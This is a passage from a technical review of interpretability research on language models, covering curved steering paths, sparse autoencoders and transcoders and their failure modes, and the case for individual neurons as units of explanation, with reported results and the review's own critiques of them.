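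Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some tasks unrelated words became more probable than any of the expected answers. The table shows how far the outputs deviated, over the whole path, from a curve fitted to the model's unedited outputs.

| Task | Following the curve | Straight line |
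|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the output move smoothly from one answer to the next. When the answers were days, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker when the answers were ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

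The curve does better partly because it passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it should produce those answers on the way, whereas the straight line uses no information about them. Both paths end at the same activation for "Thursday", so the choice between them matters only for the values in between, which a researcher reaches by steering at partial strength. Because layer 28 is close to the end of the 32-layer model, the experiment shows little about how the model computed the day.

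Representing some concepts requires a surface in activation space. When a long prompt implied that arbitrary words were neighbours on a five-by-five grid, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved surface to the activations. Moving along one of the surface's two coordinates changed the grid row and left the column almost unchanged.

Sarfati and colleagues give a clearer example of an edit that changed more than intended. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means between 300 and 700 lay along a curve. Steering the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 moved the model's mean to 500 but also made the distribution much wider. Following the curve moved the mean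 and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

Linear probes worked well at each point on this curve, with accuracies of 0.87 to 0.99 depending on the layer, but a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means got worse on pairs further away. A single steering direction has the same limitation. Sarfati and colleagues changed direction gradually by blending probes for successive means, but this preserved the distribution's width only between about 300 and 500. Their results cover only numerical prompts, where the right curve is easy to define. *Curveball Steering* (2026) similarly found that the best steering direction differed across regions of activation space, so one vector for the whole space was a compromise.

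## Sparse autoencoders: learning a dictionary of features

Researchers could account for the interference between overlapping features if they knew the model's feature vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that they use to estimate those vectors from recorded activations, without naming any concepts in advance. They usually train it on activations from one layer while keeping the language model's weights fixed.

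### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE converts an activation h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct h from that list:

encoder: z = ReLU(Eh + b)

decoder: ĥ = Vz + c

Each entry of z is a latent. The columns of V form the dictionary, and latent i adds zᵢ times column vᵢ to the reconstruction. Many papers call latents features, although it is an open question how well they match the features the model uses. Dictionaries are large. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B.

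Training adjusts E, V, b and c to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty the task would be trivial, because a dictionary made of every coordinate axis and its negative reconstructs any activation exactly, with latents that only restate the activation's entries. The penalty discourages that solution, because for a randomly oriented vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions the latents would add up to about 51, compared with 1 for a dictionary that contains the vector itself.

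In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, an SAE could use the three feature vectors in both its encoder and its decoder. If only one feature is present, the ReLU removes the interference and the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly. This also makes ablation more precise. When only the plural feature is present, the legal-text latent is 0, so ablating it changes nothing, whereas removing the whole legal-text direction weakened the plural reading.

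A sparse autoencoder can have the right vectors and still produce the wrong latents. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arrangement of vectors with all three features present, at strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The latents come out as 0.3, 0 and 0. The autoencoder recovers the features exactly only if they almost never occur together.

The penalty also makes latents too small. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. A common variant, the TopK SAE, therefore drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each activation.

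### Why low loss does not single out one dictionary

Suppose a model marks words that begin with S by adding a vector s, and marks the word "short" by adding a perpendicular vector t, both of length 1. The activation is s for "sun" and s + t for "short". Two dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

| | Dictionary 1 | Dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary vectors | s and t | s and (s + t)/√2 |
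| Latents for "sun" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Latents for "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Sum of latents for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Training favours the second dictionary because its penalty is lower, although the first matches how the model was built. In the second, the latent that seems to mean "begins with S" does not activate on "short", a failure called absorption. A survey by Shi and colleagues describes a case that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", but another latent did. Ablating this other latent lowered the correct letter's logit by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. A researcher who ablated only the "begins with S" latent could have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the first letter.

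A wider dictionary can also split one latent into several narrower ones. These may correspond to finer concepts, but splitting can lower the loss even when there are no finer concepts. Makelov and colleagues showed this with artificial data made of two clusters in 100 dimensions, where a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of λ. Training methods can reduce these problems. Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations by itself, cut absorption on the first-letter task from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less of the variance.

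Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover the true features by generating activations from 3,200 known feature vectors in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200. Recovery therefore depends heavily on the training method, and we can't tell from the reconstruction score which method has worked. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text.

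The latents an SAE learns also depend on the random starting point of its training. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of the same size and found that 94 per cent of the vectors in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, a loose threshold that allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) report that the latents that reappear across training runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others tend to be rare and to have weak effects, but they lie in subspaces that do reappear. This suggests that different runs may describe the same information with different vectors. If so, an explanation that depends on one of these latents may not hold for a retrained SAE.

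### What the dictionary leaves out

SAEs never reconstruct real activations perfectly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. A million latents would leave about 22 per cent unexplained, and no number would bring it below 18.6 per cent if the formula continued to hold.

Researchers who edit a latent usually add the reconstruction error back afterwards, so that the edit changes nothing else. This keeps the model working, but the error may contain part of the explanation. Sam Marks and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and found that about 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But when they removed the errors from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed, so their circuits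 relied on errors that nobody had interpreted.

The share of variance is also not a good guide to what matters for behaviour. In a study by Braun and colleagues, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the region around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations used two. Replacing the activation along that direction barely changed the model's output after the first token.

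### High scores on untrained networks

A dictionary has too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers often score them automatically. One language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict where else the latent activates, and the latent scores highly if the predictions are accurate.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. The random copies could not predict text, yet in many settings their SAEs scored about as well as those for the trained models. The gap between trained and random was wider for the smaller models. In a control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, scores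 fell close to chance.

A random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find latents for particular words, which may explain the high scores. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which is consistent with more abstract concepts. A high score can therefore reflect a real feature of the input, but it is not evidence that the model learned to compute the feature or uses it.

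Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE and kept the trained model. They either fixed the dictionary vectors at random values or trained them while keeping each vector's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher. The SAEs with constrained vectors scored almost as well as normal SAEs on automatic description, 0.88 against 0.90. However, the constraint leaves considerable room for learning, because a vector can satisfy it and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. Fully fixed vectors are a stricter test. SAEs with fixed vectors matched normal SAEs at finding a single latent that predicts a concept, but did worse at editing facts, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74. Learning the vectors therefore seems to help with causal edits, even though it barely changes some of the standard scores.

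### Transcoders and the two "green" latents

An SAE describes an activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts that MLP's output. It is thus a sparse substitute for the MLP's computation. Its main advantage is that connections between latents become easy to calculate. If latent i in one layer writes the vector vᵢ to the residual stream, and latent j in a later layer reads the stream with the encoder row eⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j's input is

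zᵢ (vᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product is the same for every prompt, and only zᵢ varies. This describes the model only as far as the transcoder accurately reproduces the MLP's output. Studies disagree on whether transcoders are more or less accurate than SAEs of similar sparsity. A cross-layer transcoder lets each latent write to several later layers.

Preliminary results in the May 2026 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* show why these connections matter. Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass in one word, and it answered "Green". Two cross-layer transcoder latents, A and B, were active on the same token of the prompt. Both responded most strongly to passages about green, often in computer code, and directly raised the probability of words for green. These standard descriptions didn't indicate that the latents did different things, but inhibiting B changed the answer to "Red",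 while inhibiting A left it unchanged.

The researchers then looked at which later latents each one affected, ranking the connections by their weights and by how often the latents were active together. B was connected to latents for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". A was connected to latents for colour codes in programming, such as ones that predict the next digit of a hexadecimal code. The researchers therefore expected A to matter when the model was asked for a colour's hex code. When asked for the hex value of green, the model normally answered 00FF00, but inhibiting A changed this to 0000FF, the code for blue. Both latents were therefore causes of an answer about green, but on different prompts. The hex-code result is especially good evidence because the researchers used the connections to predict A's effect before they intervened.

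To test whether this works more generally, the team collected 10 groups of 3 to 5 similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score is the correct latent's position in the ranking, rescaled so that 0 is first place and 1 is last. Random ordering would average 0.5.

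| Information given for each latent | Normalised rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the passages alone, the ranking was little better than chance. For a group of four, the best score corresponds to an average position of about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing, so downstream connections helped but were usually not enough to identify the right answer. The groups were few and deliberately difficult, and the standard descriptions may well be more useful for latents that look less alike.

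### Latents that never activate

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) examined a more basic failure, in which the dictionary contains the right vector but its latent does not activate when the feature is present. Bal trained a toy model to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and the model represented 22 of them. Bal then trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each. The better SAE kept 4 latents active at a time, and the deliberately poor one kept 13.

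For each of the 22 features, Bal found the most similar dictionary vector, presented the feature alone in 500 samples, and ablated the matching latent. Bal calls a match causally inert if the latent never activates in those samples, since ablating a latent that is already 0 cannot change the output. In the first run, 2 of the 22 matches were inert in the better SAE and 17 in the poor one. Only one of those 17 passed the usual threshold for counting a feature as recovered, a cosine similarity of 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes the 17 as 77 per cent of features that pass it.

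A second run with stricter control of the computation gives a fairer estimate. In the better SAE, all 22 matches passed the threshold, and 2 were inert. In the poor SAE, 18 passed, and 3 were inert. Some of the inert matches had a similarity above 0.999.

All five inert matches had the same cause. The toy model had stored some features as pairs of opposite vectors, and the SAE had learned one dictionary vector for each pair. Its latent activated for one feature and, because of the ReLU, stayed at 0 for the other. Bal's measure of similarity ignored the sign, so the vector counted as a near-perfect match for both. Keeping the sign would have excluded all five. Setting such a latent to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, still strongly raised the feature it never responded to, so a latent that is useless for detecting a feature can be effective for steering towards it.

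Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, from astronomy to beekeeping, each defined by 8 prompts about it and 8 that were not. Only 7 concepts had a match, even at a lower threshold of 0.5. One of the 7 was inert, but 7 is too few to estimate how often matches are inert. One dictionary vector was the closest match for 8 of the concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so the closest match to a concept can evidently have little to do with it.

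### Comparisons with simpler methods

Two large comparisons in 2025 found that simpler methods were usually better than SAEs at detecting and controlling concepts. If SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, their latents should be good at both tasks.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained on the original activations. They chose conditions in which they expected latents to help: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets but worse on average in every condition. Adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalls that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

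The benchmark AxBench tests steering by having a model follow an instruction while including a given concept in its response. A language model rates the result from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. Shi and colleagues report that prompting scored 0.894 and a light form of fine-tuning scored 0.543. Adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with SAE latents scored 0.165.

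In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. The team said it would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. One member told Sam Marks in an online exchange that this result was only part of the reason. Other applications had also failed, researchers had found problems such as absorption, and the few successes seemed "pretty niche and contrived".

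Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors. This is a fair point about probing, because a linear probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept it has to detect and can use the whole activation, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. The objection is weaker against the steering results, because amplifying a latent that represents a concept should at least make the model express that concept.

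In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenged the steering results, arguing that AxBench had used poorly labelled latents. They labelled latents in Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent received the tag "baseball", for example, if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They kept the best matches, chose a steering strength for each, and scored the results as AxBench does. On several sites, the latents scored far above AxBench's published result for SAEs and close to its result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but prompting still did better.

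The comparison favours SAEs in one respect, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags for which they had found a good latent, whereas AxBench starts from a fixed list of concepts. They also took the LoRA score from the original list. Prompting scored higher on the new tags, which suggests that these concepts were easier. Their results show that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will contain a good latent for a concept chosen in advance. They also found that choosing latents partly by their effect on the output helped only modestly. Latents chosen by when they were active mostly had the effects their labels implied. This suggests that correlations can help identify causes, although the "green" latents show that this can fail when several candidates look alike.

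### What SAEs are used for now

SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know in advance which concept to look for, or have no labelled examples of it. The Google DeepMind researcher who explained the team's decision said SAEs are best used for discovery and generating hypotheses. Marks places more value on using them to remove a known but unwanted influence. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies, using data that allowed it to rely entirely on gender. A person then read the descriptions of 67 latents in Pythia-70M and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent, while ablating 55 random latents had no effect. Marks has since acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it first appeared.

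Researchers at Anthropic use SAEs to investigate worrying model behaviour. According to the June instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), they usually start with transcripts in which a model behaved badly and look for important latents that were active, such as those for distress or for recognising a test. They can then use these latents as probes on other transcripts, or as starting points for attribution graphs, which trace influences through the model. One difficulty is that even a short transcript can activate thousands of latents, many of them about syntax.

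To reduce the number, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-7B over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one conversation, the assistant had wrongly given 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the new SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the new SAE's latents as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But they were less specific. The judge picked out the right turn from ten 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary SAE.

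## Individual neurons as the unit of explanation

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because they had given up on the model's own neurons. A neuron has some clear advantages over a learned latent because it is part of the model. Using it leaves no reconstruction error, and it stays the same when someone repeats the analysis. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early.

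### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known objection is that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents such neurons as the standard finding and attributes them partly to superposition.

Early results from language models looked even worse. Cammarata describes two from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. When Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used.

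*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two more reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. Models seem to represent the same concept differently in different layers, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 5 to one in layer 25. Facts also seem to be spread over many neurons, so there may be no single neuron responsible for a model recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

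### The two poles of a neuron

Some of the apparent mixing comes from ignoring the sign of a neuron's activation. In the gated MLPs of most recent models, a neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are the dot products of the incoming vector with the neuron's gate weights and up weights. SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) is close to g when g is large and close to 0 when g is very negative. The neuron adds its fixed output vector w, multiplied by a, to the residual stream.

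With g = 4 and u = 2, the activation is about 7.9. With u = −2 it is about −7.9, so the neuron subtracts w instead of adding it. If g is −4, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is about −0.14 for u = 2 and 0.14 for u = −2. A neuron can therefore act strongly in two opposite ways, which researchers call its poles.

The poles usually respond to different inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a strongly active neuron responds mainly to one direction, which is the up weights plus the gate weights for the positive pole and the up weights minus the gate weights for the negative pole. These two directions are nearly perpendicular. A researcher who described both poles together could easily conclude that the neuron responded to unrelated things, so recent studies often treat each pole as a separate unit.

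### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Where one looks in the MLP also matters. Earlier circuit studies had compared learned features with the entries of the MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues compared them with the neurons' activations, which the down-projection matrix turns into that output vector.

Suppose only one neuron in an MLP is active, with an activation of 3 and an output vector of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Before the down-projection, one number describes what the MLP has done. Afterwards, the output is (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5), so a circuit needs all four entries to preserve the same effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Arora and colleagues studied, an output vector has 4,096 entries. Its coordinates are also arbitrary, like those of the residual stream, whereas the neurons' coordinates are not. Using the activations before the down-projection instead of the MLP outputs made circuits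 for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller.

The remaining disadvantage came from the method for choosing neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a neuron's estimated effect over several steps between its values on the two prompts. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers when estimating each neuron's effect, so it needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the benchmark's four sentence structures. Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features needed about as many units.

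This is strong evidence that a few neurons control the choice between singular and plural verbs, but it doesn't show that 200 neurons are enough to produce a verb. The test leaves the attention heads working and sets all other MLP neurons to their averages on similar sentences, which preserves whatever those sentences have in common.

Arora and colleagues also asked whether people could make sense of such neurons. They gave the chat version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the output for this question. They picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the labels for five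 of the groups, but had no such effect for the sixth, "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

Intervening on a single neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of 50 questions. The descriptions correctly predicted the effects of interventions, which is much better evidence than the descriptions alone. But the account covers 23 neurons, chosen partly because they were easy to describe, and leaves the other 234 largely unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

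### Recursive generalization and the 90 per cent estimate

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader claim than Arora and colleagues. In an informal essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Part of that evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the image model InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no published second example.

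Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the retrained network should still have shown it, because it had the same number of neurons. Smaller versions of the network had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds of car, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things. These results come from image models, and the toy model of superposition still shows that a network can learn to overlap unrelated features under the right conditions.

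Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing in language model neurons to recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role broadens in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think that "iy" and "do it yourself" shared a neuron by chance.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. These figures are not precise, according to the essay, because they depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one function, such as whether to merge similar idioms in two languages. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other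 voyages and to steam engines.

Imperfect tools can also make a neuron's activations seem less related than they are. Many of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat". The tool did not detect this pattern because it used only the preceding text.

"One main job" is a loose standard. A chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas after the fact, so a plausible chain is weak evidence that a neuron has one main job. But recursive generalization also predicts that the offshoots appear in order during training, which can be tested. Cammarata reports that this has held everywhere he has looked, and he considers the exact percentage less important than why things share a neuron.

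A shared origin is not enough for a causal explanation. If later layers need to treat "iy" and "do it yourself" differently, ablating the neuron disturbs two computations, even if one grew naturally out of the other. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) promises a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure, which may provide an independent estimate.

### Strong activations and weak ones

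Many doubts about neurons concern their weaker activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested how much these activations matter. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token and layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent.

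An average can hide large effects on particular behaviours. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9 per cent increase would be 0.058. This could mean that every correct token became about 6 per cent less probable, or that 99 in 100 were unaffected and the other became about 330 times less probable. A researcher who wants to explain a rare behaviour would therefore have to repeat the ablation on prompts that produce it.

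The headline figure also leaves out the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Counting those neurons, inneratom-ai calculated that the model had kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed for the same loss to 12 per cent, although the number needed per token rises with model size.

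The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only legal text to an expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in law. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

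Shabalin and Piotrowski found a clearer difference between strong and weak activations. They measured how easy it is to tell examples that activate one unit from examples that activate others. When they used only the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as the features of transcoders, the sparse substitutes for MLPs described earlier. When they used examples from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than those of the transcoder features. The weaker examples often formed several groups, each of them coherent.

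Discarding the weak activations also worked poorly in experiments on Gemma 3 4B, giving an inaccurate copy of each MLP's output and poor predictions. Adding a trained linear correction made the predictions better than those of a model built from transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. This suggests that the weak activations matter together, but that one matrix per layer can replace much of their contribution.

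Transcoders also provide indirect support for using neurons as the unit of explanation. A transcoder's training doesn't require its features to match neurons, yet Shabalin and Piotrowski found many features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for more than half of all feature activations.

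The neuron-like features were also far more stable than the others. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, around 94 per cent of them reappeared when training started from a different random point, compared with about 9 per cent of the other features. Some resemblance between features and neurons is expected, because a transcoder has much the same form as an MLP, with each feature reading from one direction and writing to another. The result does not extend to early layers, where few active features resembled neurons.

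### Descriptions that predict activations

Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron by its computational role, which they infer from the neurons that activate it and the later neurons that use its output. They group similar roles into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for "Tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activations have a few roles that a short description can cover.

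AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on each neuron, and the researchers then tested them in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict from the description whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95 per cent accuracy against random text |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token and put them back into the model after ablating it | Recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be restored |
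| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

Random text makes the first test fairly easy. A description that mentions Colorado is enough to distinguish a passage about Denver from a recipe, but it might not show whether the neuron also fires for Utah. Accuracy of 95 per cent can also mean many false alarms if the neuron rarely fires. If it fires in one passage in 1,000, and the description wrongly predicts firing in 5 per cent of the others, there will be about 50 false alarms for each correct detection.

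The simulation is a better test because it measures an effect on the model. Suppose that ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and at most 0.08 of that can be restored. A simulation that recovers 73 per cent of that 0.08 would lower the loss by about 0.058. The description therefore captures most of what the neuron's strong activations do for the model's predictions, but it might still miss the activations that matter for a particular behaviour.

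### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap, who also published in November 2026, start from a neuron's effect on the output instead of the inputs that activate it. A neuron always writes a multiple of the same vector, so it can have similar effects on unrelated inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron in layer 28 is active on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel and on another about a password-cracking tool. The answers are John and John the Ripper, and the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

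They read the output vectors with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

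This result is narrower than Cammarata's estimate that most poles have one main function. The "John" neuron passes, but we still need two explanations for why it activates, one about scripture and one about software. The lens may also miss effects that are hard to name, such as a small adjustment that many later neurons use.

The same experiments address the other two objections to neurons. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that the layers share coordinates, at least for neuron outputs. Shone and Dunlap agree that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap consider the fact readable even though it is distributed.

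*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* uses neurons to steer behaviour and to detect harmful text. Adding neurons' output vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### From described neurons to an explained behaviour

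Even a perfect description of every neuron might not explain a behaviour, because the explanation may lie in how neurons combine. Suppose neuron A detects a plural subject and neuron B detects a question, and each is independently active on half of the prompts. Later layers give a logit difference of 2 if A and B are both active or both inactive, and −2 otherwise.

Switching neuron A on raises the logit difference by 4 when neuron B is active and lowers it by 4 when B is inactive, so A's average effect is zero. B's average effect is also zero. Someone who knew exactly what each neuron detects and had measured each one's average effect would conclude that neither matters, although together they fully determine the output. Explaining this behaviour requires knowing the rule that later layers apply to the pair.

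In a real model, describing the rules can take far more space than listing the neurons. When Arora and colleagues looked for the connections behind subject-verb agreement, they began with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. Their best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. That averages 100 connections per neuron, even though the behaviour is a choice between two forms of a verb. Tigges and colleagues use connections to define a neuron's modes, but a summary of one neuron's connections still describes only that neuron.

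Some concepts may also have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, they selected the best unit and checked whether the phrase caused its strongest activation. It did for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Probes on neurons still detected the phrases with an average AUROC of 0.988, another case of a property that was decodable but had no dedicated unit. In a larger mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B, the phrase caused the strongest activation for 20.1 per cent of the neurons, so the gap may narrow in models with more neurons.

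Combinations of neurons can be better units of explanation in image models too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image model, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components accounted for more of the network's behaviour and were easier to understand. Cammarata's results with InceptionV1 suggest that a newer architecture might have produced neurons that were easier to understand, but we can't infer that for AlexNet without retraining it.

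A fluent description is weak evidence, as the high scores of autoencoders trained on random networks showed. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) extend that warning to other methods, including some causal ones. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. Comparisons with random directions, which Tigges and colleagues include, help guard against this problem. Running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model would also help.

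The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers want interpretability mainly for surprising behaviour, so success on familiar text is not enough. The post proposes tests on nonsense, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. Tigges and colleagues partly address this concern by generating text to activate neurons, which shows that their neuron descriptions hold beyond the examples in the corpus. But this method tests whether one neuron fires, and a model's response to a malicious prompt depends on many neurons.

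## What model size does to the search for causes

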